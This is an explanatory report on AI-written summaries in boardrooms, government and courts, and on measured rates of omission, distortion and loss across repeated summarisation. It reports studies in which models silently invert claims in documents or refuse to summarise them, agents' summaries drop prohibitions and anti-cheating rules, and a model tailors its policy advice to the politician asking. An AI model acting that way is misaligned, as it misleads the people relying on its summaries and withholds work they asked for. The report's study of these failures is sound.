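All these figures concern boards' own use of AI, though comments from Deloitte's respondents suggest that some of the use they reported was by managers writing board papers. A director who has never used a chatbot may therefore still read AI-written accounts. Half of OnBoard's respondents said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient. Executives can also receive AI-written accounts. Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, began using Board Intelligence's software in April 2026 to analyse and summarise documents for executives before meetings, according to Chandler. The surveys don't show how many board papers AI wrote in whole or in part, which would matter more than how many directors have a ChatGPT account.

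### What ministers type

AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, has tried to find out how ministers use chatbots. The group's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes its requests to the German government for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities.

The digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used AI chatbots as minister. But Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, especially Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks for a structure and two or three further ideas, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. Both statements could be true if he does this only as a private citizen, which AlgorithmWatch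 finds hard to believe. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, and the chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published.

In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven prompts that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government refused later requests for broader lists as "vexatious". Neither Wildberger's account nor Kyle's published prompts involve summarising a document. They are good evidence that ministers consult chatbots, but very little evidence about whether they rely on AI-written briefings.

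AlgorithmWatch wanted the prompts because wording can change the advice. In one of its tests, a model answered two emails asking which position on AI regulation the evidence supports. It told the office of a centre-left politician that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and the office of a centre-right politician that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times. The emails also described different worries about regulation, so the politician's name may not have caused the reversal. AlgorithmWatch adds that similar changes had no such effect in other cases. Still, a minister who saw only one reply would not know that the other existed.

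### Officials and judges

Most figures on civil servants' use of AI count accounts. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its own staff, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise. These 2025 figures are already out of date, and message counts don't distinguish requests to summarise long reports from requests to shorten emails. All asylum caseworkers have a Home Office tool that only summarises, but some may not use it. None of these counts covers bank supervisors or market regulators, so they don't show how many examiners use AI to read firms' filings.

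Officials' use of AI also affects ministers who never use a chatbot themselves. Some tools that governments have built for their staff can present information as a Cabinet note. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Institute for Government, a British think tank, is concerned that chatbot answers may pass from officials to senior officials to ministers without anyone questioning the trade-offs in them.

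The evidence on judges concerns permission and training. Eastern Eye reports that training materials for UK immigration judges encourage them to use their version of Copilot. The tool can index the evidence, list the issues in dispute and put that list into a decision template. In a training video, Lord Justice Dingemans, the senior president of tribunals, said this work comes "pre-done", so judges arrive better prepared. HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, describes the tool more narrowly, saying that it focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and plays no part in weighing evidence. Neither account covers how many judges use the summaries, or how often.

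Judges may also ask the AI to check their decisions against summaries of the evidence and submissions, and to point out anything they have not addressed. This could catch an oversight. But if the AI uses the same summaries that the judge read before the hearing, it will also miss any arrest that those summaries leave out.

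## How often do AI summaries omit, distort or invent facts?

Published error rates vary too widely to show whether an omission, such as an arrest missing from a judge's AI-written timeline, is rare or common. For medical summaries alone, the rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test the systems that write them. The rates differ partly because some systems are worse than others and partly because researchers count different things.

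### Counting claims

A careful count begins by splitting the text into single claims, each small enough to be either supported or unsupported. "They arrested her in 2022 and held her for nine days" contains two. The checker then works in both directions. Starting from the summary, she looks up each claim in the source and finds the fabrications and distortions. Starting from the source, she looks for each important claim in the summary and finds the omissions. This gives two rates:

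Unsupported-claim rate = claims in the summary that the source does not support ÷ all claims in the summary

Omission rate = key claims in the source that the summary lacks ÷ all key claims in the source

Suppose the summary of the fictional asylum claimant's file makes 20 claims. One is a fabrication (the lawyer she never mentioned) and one is a distortion ("police arrested her", when she only thought the people who arrested her were police). The unsupported-claim rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. An experienced caseworker lists eight key claims in the transcript, and the summary omits two, the 2023 arrest and a beating. The omission rate is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

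A system can have a low rate of unsupported claims and a very high rate of omissions. A summary consisting only of "They arrested her in 2022" would contain no unsupported claims but omit seven of the eight key ones.

The omission rate also depends on who draws up the list. If a second caseworker listed twelve key claims, and the summary contained the extra four, its omission rate would fall to 17%. Counting fabrications requires no such list, because the checker can look up each claim in the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a missing fact leaves nothing in the summary to inspect. Even their own detection method works only once someone has named the fact to look for. This is probably one reason researchers publish more figures on invented facts than on missing ones.

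### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

In a study by Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical summaries and found hallucinations in about 191 of them (1.47%), as Williams reports in *Faithful by Design* (2026). They classed about 84 of the hallucinations (44%) as major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

Doctors read whole summaries, though. If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one is

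1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.0147, the chance of at least one error is 14% in a ten-sentence summary, 26% in twenty sentences and 52% in fifty. Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, which would make the true shares lower. Still, a supplier could accurately describe the same product as wrong in 1.5% of sentences or in about a quarter of twenty-sentence summaries.

*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, a study of reports on operations to remove clots from the brain's arteries, gives hallucination rates of 23–25%. If those are percentages of reports, they match Asgari's rate for reports of about 19 sentences. About 45% of the hallucinations concerned the side of the blood vessel, which is more worrying than the total because a summary could have "left" where the surgeon had written "right". A count of errors gives that error the same weight as a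 wrong minute in the timing.

The number of sentences in a summary doesn't explain every difference between studies. Williams had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers (the bodies that fund treatment), in 150 to 200 words each, and told them to add nothing from outside the trial record. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries for unsupported claims, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55, so at most 14 can have scored a 3, and at least 37 (73%) contained at least a minor unsupported claim. Asgari's rate would predict about 14% for summaries of that length, which have perhaps ten sentences.

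The annotator may have been strict, and nobody repeated the scoring. The task also differs, because explaining a trial's results to a patient leaves more room for unsupported statements than condensing a medical record does.

### Five recent models against human writers

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. It used five collections that already included human summaries: Chinese web novels, scientific papers retold as news, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

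For each of 1,820 items, three raters saw the source and six unlabelled summaries in random order. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The raters were paid members of the public, drawn from the 167 of 787 candidates who passed a qualifying test.

The human summaries beat those of all five models, with win rates from 0.66 to 0.90, where 0.5 would mean no preference. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source, so they conveyed more of the important content in fewer words.

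This split is awkward for a director who reads only the summary. The models did best on coherence, which she can judge from the page, but she needs the source to judge whether the summary is faithful or complete.

Earlier researchers found that readers liked AI summaries at least as much as human ones, and some concluded that the problem was solved. Liu and colleagues attribute this finding to asking readers for a single overall verdict, which favours smooth writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Liu's raters also preferred human summaries when ranking them overall. Perhaps scoring faithfulness first made them look harder at the content.

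The human lead survived several further checks:

- The five models, acting as judges, also preferred the human summaries, with win rates of 0.70 to 0.95. Liu and colleagues left out each model's verdict on its own work.
- The models might have met the published human summaries during training. So 81 people wrote 120 new ones without AI, with up to two hours for each. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness grew in all five collections.
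- Among the scientific papers, the lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third to 0.57 for the longest, and on informativeness from 0.18 to 0.54. These seem to be the AI judges' scores.

The effect of length matters most for decision-makers, who turn to AI summaries mainly because the originals are long. But the study's human standard is a person with plenty of time, which many officials don't have. The study also contains no interviews, other conversations or clinical notes. Raters can only judge a summary's faithfulness if they have read the source properly, which is hard when it is a very long novel.

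Average ratings also don't show how many summaries are bad. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, compared AI and physician notes for patients leaving the emergency department. The AI notes averaged 4.00 out of 5 for completeness and the physicians' notes 4.16, but 8% of the ratings for AI notes were a 2, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes.

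### The source or the wider world

Liu and colleagues also used four automatic checkers that split each summary into claims and look for evidence for each one. In one version, the checkers could use only the source document. The table shows the average share of claims for which they found support.

| Material | Human summaries | Average of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84% | 78% |
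| Scientific papers retold as news | 69% | 74% |
| News articles on one event | 82% | 75% |
| Scientific talks | 80% | 73% |
| EU laws | 85% | 79% |

The models did better than the human writers only on the scientific papers. Journalists who explain a paper to the public add true background that the paper doesn't contain, and a check against the source alone counts this as unsupported. When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries did better here too.

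The right check depends on the job. The web version suits a newspaper article, which should explain its terms. An asylum summary needs the source-only check because it should add nothing to the claimant's testimony.

The table's percentages are poor estimates of how often summaries are wrong. In the human summaries of EU laws, 15% of claims were marked as unsupported by the law. Those are the official summaries, so the checking probably missed some of the evidence. If so, some of the 21% of claims marked unsupported in a model's summaries are probably accurate too. The six-point gap between people and models is more reliable than either figure alone, though GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, did the checking.

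### Summaries that are broader than their source

A summary can overstate its source without inventing any facts. For example, "In this trial, 62% of patients improved" may become "the treatment helps patients". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted three kinds of overstatement in 4,900 summaries by ten models: dropping the quantity, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

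Twenty of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. Across the prompts that Peters and Chin-Yee tried, the increases for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points. The changes for the Claude models ranged from a decrease of 1 point to an increase of 20.

They also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. They reported that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but that figure (4.85) is an odds ratio. If 30% of the experts' summaries overgeneralised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries did, a little over twice the experts' rate.

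The definition is also strict, since even a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts, and such changes are often harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified, but they didn't test whether these were. The newest models they tested date from early 2025. The GPT-4o results may still matter for the Home Office's asylum tool, which reportedly uses that model, although interview transcripts are very different from medical abstracts.

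### Sources that contradict what the model has learned

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (*Emergent Unfaithfulness*, 2026) tested how a model summarises a document containing a claim that conflicts with the model's training. They built 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair have the same wording except for one claim, which each presents as the conclusion of a large study. In one pair, the first document reports that babies should sleep on their backs, and the second reports that they should sleep on their stomachs. The model has to summarise each document in one sentence.

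A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases, even if the model adds a separate warning that it is false. Zahraei and colleagues call the difference between the two conditions the FaithGap:

FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the claim agrees with the model's training − share when it conflicts

All 22 model versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In some failures, the summary softened the claim or added a correction. In others, the model refused the task. The worst failure is *silent inversion*, in which the summary reports the opposite of the source without indicating the change. A reader would wrongly believe that the study recommended putting babies on their backs, and would have no reason to check.

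| Model | Faithful when the claim agrees | Faithful when it conflicts | FaithGap (points) | Silent inversions on safety topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97.1% | 89.9% | 7.2 | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95.7% | 69.6% | 26.1 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 99.1% | 78.6% | 20.5 | 14.5% |
| Tulu-3 70B, after preference training | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 66.7% | 32.3 | 1.3% |

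The last column covers conflicting claims about health, science and social groups. Claude Sonnet and Tulu-3 have almost the same gap on these topics, but they fail in very different ways. Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the documents, while Tulu-3 reversed the claim in nearly half of them. A refusal is a nuisance, but the caseworker notices it and opens the transcript. The FaithGap counts both refusals and reversals as failures, so it is a bad guide to which model is more dangerous to rely on.

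Zahraei and colleagues conclude that better models are less faithful. This mostly holds within a family of models. Llama's gap, for example, more than triples from the small version (8B, for 8 billion parameters) to the large one. The pattern holds less well across companies, since GPT-4o has a smaller gap than the large Llama.

The researchers trace much of the problem to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. In Tulu-3 70B, this stage raised silent inversions on safety topics from 6.2% to 46.9%. A summary that repeats a harmful falsehood looks like the worse answer, so the model may learn to avoid repeating such falsehoods even when the task is to report them. Safety examples are only part of the cause. When the researchers removed them from a smaller model's training, faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points,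 but the overall gap fell from 21.8 to 20.2 points.

These results come from an artificial test. The documents average 264 words, many of the claims are absurd (one is that the Sun orbits the Earth), and one-sentence summaries leave little room for a warning. An AI judge classified the summaries. Its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful matched those of the majority of five people on all 100 examples, but the main test alone involved more than 41,000 summaries.

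Failures were milder when Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, with only 2 silent inversions in 4,592 summaries. When simply asked for a summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37% and 46% of the posts, mostly by hedging. That range is probably too high for practical purposes, because the judge was told to count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging, when in a briefing they are often just good attribution.

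The gap almost disappeared on contested questions, where the models had no firm answer from training. A model has learned nothing about whether a particular woman was arrested in 2023, so this mechanism shouldn't affect how it reports her arrests. It is more likely to affect how the model reports her statements about an ethnic or religious group, since claims about such groups make up most of the safety topics in the test.

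### Asking for accuracy

Adding "be accurate" to the prompt has had mixed results in preventing these errors, so an organisation would have to test it on its own model.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies backfired, as the number of medical summaries with broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 out of 100. Liu and colleagues got a modest benefit from detailed instructions. The human win rate on faithfulness fell from 0.74 when the models had only a one-line request to 0.68 when they had guidance on the material and on what makes a good summary. Asking a model to list the main claims before writing reduced it further, to 0.65.

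Zahraei and colleagues told fifteen models to report only what the document states and to add no opinion. The typical model improved by 8.8 points, but five did not improve or got worse. Without the instruction, Gemma-3 12B often repeated a false claim and then added a warning, which counted as faithful. The instruction banned such warnings, and the model's share of faithful summaries fell by 26.3 points on claims about social groups.

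### Why no single rate exists

The choice of product alone can double the error rate. In a comparison of news summaries cited by Peters and Chin-Yee, the share of misrepresentations was 15% for GPT models, 17% for Perplexity, 27% for Copilot and 34% for Gemini. The figures in the table below also differ in their units (sentences, summaries, rankings or percentage points) and in their source texts, which include medical records and invented studies, so an average of them would be meaningless. None of them comes from summaries of asylum interviews or board papers.

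| Source | What the figure measures | Result | Why it doesn't apply everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues, as cited by Williams | Sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% | The share of whole summaries with an error would be much higher. |
| Williams | Summaries with at least a minor unsupported claim | At least 37 of 51 | One person did all the scoring. |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparisons in which raters preferred the human summary | 66–90% | A preference doesn't show how many errors either summary contains. |
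| Liu and colleagues | Claims in summaries of EU laws for which checkers found no support in the source | 21% for models, 15% for people | Some of these claims are probably correct. |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Extra ChatGPT-4o summaries with broad conclusions, per 100 medical abstracts | 45–60, depending on the prompt | Harmless changes of tense count too. |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Fall in faithful summaries when a claim conflicts with training | 3.8–32.3 points | The documents are artificial, and open refusals count as failures. |

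## What is lost when summaries are summarised again?

Most published error rates are for a single summary of an original document. A board paper is often further from the source record, because its author works from a report that already summarises other people's notes. Even if each version is fairly faithful to the one before it, the last can still mislead the board about the source record.

### From a team note to a board paper

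Suppose a bank sends a team to look for accounts that customers never asked for. The team reads the customer files and writes a note. Three more authors then each write a text based only on the previous one. An AI system could write any of the four texts.

| Layer | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 1. Team note | "We found 14 suspect accounts. They look like isolated cases, but we could check only three branches, and one manager would not release her files." |
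| 2. Department report | "Checks at three branches found 14 suspect accounts, which appear to be isolated cases." |
| 3. Executive summary | "A review found 14 isolated cases of suspect accounts." |
| 4. Board paper | "A review found no systemic problem with account opening." |

None of the writers lied, and managers make edits like these every day. But a director who reads the fourth text can't tell whether the team checked three branches or three hundred, and has no reason to ask about the manager who kept her files.

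In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The next reader can decide whether to trust the sender, but cannot re-examine the question without the evidence. March and Simon did not regard this as misconduct. No organisation could work if everyone received all the files, and the person closest to the evidence is often the best judge of it. That person also gains a good deal of influence over everyone higher up.

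### Ninety facts and ten caveats

A simple calculation shows why the losses are hard to notice. Suppose the customer files contain 100 facts that matter. Ninety are salient, such as names, dates and amounts, and ten are caveats, such as "only three branches". Each layer keeps a salient fact with probability 0.98 and a caveat with probability 0.5. The expected number of facts left after *n* layers is

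90 × 0.98ⁿ + 10 × 0.5ⁿ

| After layer | Salient facts | Caveats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 | 5.0 | 93.2 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 2.5 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 1.3 | 86.0 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 0.6 | 83.6 |

After four rewritings, the board paper keeps about 84 of the 100 facts but an average of only 0.6 of the ten caveats. If the losses are independent, there is a 52% chance that no caveat reaches the board.

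Testing each layer separately would make the loss look even smaller. The four authors keep 93%, 95%, 97% and 97% of the facts they receive. The scores rise because fewer caveats remain for the later authors to drop.

### Two theorems about second-hand information

Let *X* stand for what happened at the branches, *Y* for the customer files, and *Z* for a summary whose author uses only *Y*. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much someone's uncertainty about *X* falls when they learn *Y*. The *data processing inequality* states that

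I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting cannot add information about the events beyond what the files contain. The same is true at every layer, so the board paper cannot contain more information about the branches than the executive summary does.

*ConCise* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for evidence in several rounds, applies this to summaries that a model rewrites after each round. It argues that each rewriting loses more of the facts from early rounds, whereas conclusions that the system adds to a list and never rewrites are preserved. The inequality is slightly weaker than that claim, because it allows for a rewriting that loses nothing. A list that is never rewritten also preserves mistakes, so if "isolated cases" was a bad inference, it stays on the list.

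The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result about decisions in the early 1950s. *Z* is a *garbling* of *Y* if someone could produce it from *Y*, perhaps with some random error, without another look at *X*. Let *d* be a rule for choosing an action after seeing a signal, and *u* the resulting payoff. If *Z* is a garbling of *Y*, then for every decision problem

max E[u(d(Z), X)] ≤ max E[u(d(Y), X)]

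where each maximum is over all possible rules *d*. A person who makes the best use of what she reads therefore does at least as well, on average, with the files as with the summary, whatever she has to decide. Blackwell also proved the converse: if one signal is at least as good as another for every decision, the other is a garbling of it.

### A director with twenty minutes

The obvious objection is that nobody makes the best use of a roomful of files. Blackwell's decision-maker reads and understands everything without time or effort, but a director may have only twenty minutes to read them.

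The objection is right, but the bank example shows its limits. Suppose the director could read a tenth of the files in her twenty minutes, and the facts are spread evenly. She could expect to find nine salient facts and one caveat. In the same time, the board paper would give her 83 salient facts and, on average, 0.6 of a caveat. She is far better off with the board paper for most decisions, but even a hasty look at the files would be more likely to turn up a caveat.

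The theorems are consistent with this. What she learns from a tenth of the files is also a garbling of them, and neither theorem determines which of two garblings is better. They also don't show that the lost information mattered to her decision. Both assume that the summary's author has no other source, but an executive who phones the uncooperative manager before writing can add information that the department report lacked.

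There is some evidence, from AI models rather than people, that a short summary can be more useful than a long record. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models answered easy questions in long dialogues. After the twentieth turn, they scored 10–14% with the whole dialogue history and 82–86% with a short summary of where things stood. That summary had been verified, which is often not the case for a board paper. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes cases in which a model gave more focused replies after summaries replaced its own earlier answers, because it stopped rehashing half-finished ideas.

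Training a summariser purely to be useful would not solve the problem. *MaxIM* (2026) argues that such a system can succeed by inventing plausible text that points to the right answer, without drawing on the record.

### What models lose when they rewrite each other

Psychologists have studied chains of retelling since Frederic Bartlett's work in 1932. Mathematical models predict that the content drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, as *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) explains. Several groups have now put language models in such chains.

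In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tested six models on 20 human-written texts. They ran five 50-step chains for each combination of model, text and task (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it). For each property of the text, such as its length or how positive it sounded, they fitted a line that predicted the final value from the original one. A flat line would mean that chains end at the same value wherever they start. In every condition, the chains moved at least somewhat towards a common end point. The effect was strongest for toxicity (rude or abusive language), which fell quickly to almost zero.

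Results after one step did not reliably predict results after several. In one comparison, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after the first step, but by the ninth Llama3-8B was much less toxic. The experiment did not track facts, so it shows that texts drift but not whether they become less accurate.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. Another model checked the claims in each English version against the original. Little was lost when the other language was French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, the original supported only 5–8% of the claims by the tenth round, though each of these rounds involved three to five translations.

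When one news article was repeatedly translated through Thai, the figure of 50,000 survived but the events changed. The original was about a lorry driver whom a court had fined after his load of slabs wrote off a £50,000 car. By round ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. By round 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the best current systems would probably do much better.

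The experiment closest to a reporting chain is Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 separate chains of 100 steps each and tracked 26 pieces of information.

On average 8.8 of the 26 survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The place name survived in every chain. Vote counts, dates and people's names had half-lives of 7 to 57 steps, while hedges, such as the warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. These half-lives are close to those in the bank example, where survival rates of 0.98 and 0.5 give half-lives of about 34 steps and one step. But the article contained only two hedges, so the match is weak evidence.

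Repeated rewriting made tentative texts sound more certain and confident texts less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 before the rewriting and near 4.4 after it. A board could therefore receive a guess and a well-founded warning in the same moderately confident tone.

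Much of the disagreement was also lost. A text about data privacy contained three perspectives, and on average fewer than one (0.91) remained. From a text with four competing arguments about a policy, the models kept 25% of the content of the strong arguments and 14% of the content of the weak ones. Busy readers often want the stronger arguments, but an objection that sounds weak may turn out to be right.

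At the end of each chain, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the text for a human reader. This restored almost none of the lost facts. It also changed the tone of some personal posts. Of the anxious ones, 96% were still recognisably anxious after 100 steps between AI agents, but only 27% were after the rewrite, and most of the rest had become hopeful. People who read the relayed library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, and almost none could name the councillor who had opposed the plan. Readers of the original answered 81% correctly.

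### Agents that summarise their own work

AI agents that work for hours summarise their own summaries. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent nears the limit, the software prompts it to summarise its progress, then deletes the earlier text, and the agent continues from the summary. Programmers call this *compaction*.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated summarisation with recent models. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a computer program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instruction to summarise explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

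Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary lost 6.2% of the users' instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what not to touch. They suspect that a model keeps the information it needs to continue, and a prohibition is needed only to continue correctly. An agent can also rediscover what it is building by opening its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

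For the two models with the largest reading capacity, scores on the main tasks barely changed with how often compaction happened. This supports the case for summaries, but it also means that a manager who looked only at finished work would not have noticed the missing rules. The cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so lost rules did not explain it.

In practice, the rate of loss changes from round to round, unlike in the bank example. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), the loss sped up. A model kept 91% of 20 project constraints after one round of summarising but only 46% after three. If it had kept 91% each round, 75% would have been left. The model gave no sign that anything was missing and carried on with default choices. In the experiment by Salle and colleagues, the loss slowed down. The first summary kept 69% of the rules and the tenth still had 36%, while a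 constant rate would have left about 3%.

Some summaries also absorb uncertainty in March and Simon's sense. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) examined 15 failed tasks and found that in two-thirds of them, model-written summaries had stated uncertain matters as definite. These failures can't show how common the problem is in successful work. More generally, agents that worked from summaries answered more often and were right less often.

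### What slowed the losses

Narrow instructions helped preserve the content. Perez and colleagues found the least drift when they asked for a rephrasing that kept the meaning, and Mohamed and colleagues lost fewer facts with a prompt that forbade the model to add, omit or change any detail. But whoever writes a board paper can't follow that second instruction, because they have to leave details out.

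Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how consistently the software picks the most likely word, helped preserve accuracy in the translation chains. With the temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, but a mistake made early probably persists through later rounds.

The number of rules against cheating that summaries left out depended heavily on the model. Of the three rules, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. A good score on one rewrite is not enough reason to choose a model. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit documents and then reverse each edit, for example by splitting a ledger into categories and merging it again. After two steps, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 matched the original almost equally well (91.5 and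 91.1 out of 100), but after 20 steps they scored 48.3 and 64.1. The best three models scored between 89 and 94 after four steps and between 71 and 81 after 20. Giving models tools to edit the files directly did not help.

Keeping exact quotations looks like the most promising way to preserve caveats. *KV-LTM* (2026) reports a test in which a model repeatedly summarised a conversation containing instructions such as "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are labels in computer code). The summary tended to keep "use type hints" but drop "everywhere", and only 14% of the instructions survived exactly. A method that stored quotations kept 93%. These figures come from a preprint by a single researcher, who was comparing their own method with alternatives.

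Quotations also take up space. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that grew with every session. The fact moved from the middle of the text towards the end, and the word limit cut it off between sessions 30 and 35. Board papers have page limits too, so an author who keeps every caveat word for word has to leave out something else.

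## How do AI-built dashboards and counts mislead?

One percentage on a dashboard can summarise 10,000 complaints. AI systems help produce such figures in two ways. They label free text, such as complaints, incident reports or replies to a public consultation, and ordinary software counts the labels. They also turn a manager's typed question into a database query, and other software runs the query and charts the results. In both cases the arithmetic is reliable, and the mistakes are in the labels or the query.

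### When complaints double and the chart rises by a quarter

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 customer messages a month, and a model labels each one as a complaint or not. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual complaints that the model labels as complaints, here 90%. *Specificity* is the share of other messages that it labels as not complaints, here 95%.

If 2% of the messages are genuine complaints, there are 200, and the model finds 180 of them. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,800 messages, which adds 490 false alarms. The dashboard shows 670 complaints, or 6.7%. If *p* is the true rate, the general formula is

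Observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the true rate doubles to 4%, the model finds 360 of the 400 complaints and adds 480 false alarms, so the dashboard shows 8.4%. Complaints have doubled, but a director sees a rise of only a quarter. The rise in percentage points is nearly right (1.7 instead of 2), because the number of false alarms barely changes.

The chart can also rise when complaints haven't increased. If specificity fell from 95% to 93.3%, the dashboard figure would go from 6.7% to 8.4%. A new model or a reworded prompt could cause this drop. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that small changes to the prompt affected the results of the department's own labelling tool, and that staff had to rewrite and retest their prompts whenever they changed models.

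False alarms matter most for rare events. With the same two rates, the dashboard would undercount complaints if more than a third of the messages were real complaints.

### Working back to the true rate

A bank that knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

True rate = (observed rate − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 2%. Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, to correct for imperfect medical tests. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, applies it to counts that language models produce.

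To find the two rates, people have to label some of the messages by hand, preferably without seeing the model's labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) puts estimates from such a sample into the formula. The sample needs enough genuine complaints to measure sensitivity, and 500 random messages would contain only about ten. It also needs many ordinary messages, because a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. If the bank estimated specificity at 94% instead of 95%, its corrected rate would be 0.8%, and at 96% it would be 3.1%. Measuring specificity to within one percentage point takes nearly 2,000 ordinary messages.

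The bank has to do this more than once. If a price rise brings in thousands of angry messages of a new kind, the model may mislabel a larger share of them than it did in the old sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the estimator with *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects the count by the average gap between human and model labels in the sample. If the model labels 6.7% of the sample as complaints and staff label 2%, the bank subtracts 4.7 points from the model's overall figure. This correction also works only if the sample resembles the rest of the messages.

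### Consult and the Scottish replies

The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 replies. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the replies. Consult suggests themes for each question, and officials edit them. A language model then assigns themes to every reply, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) studied Consult's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to each reply and changed any they disagreed with. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the replies.

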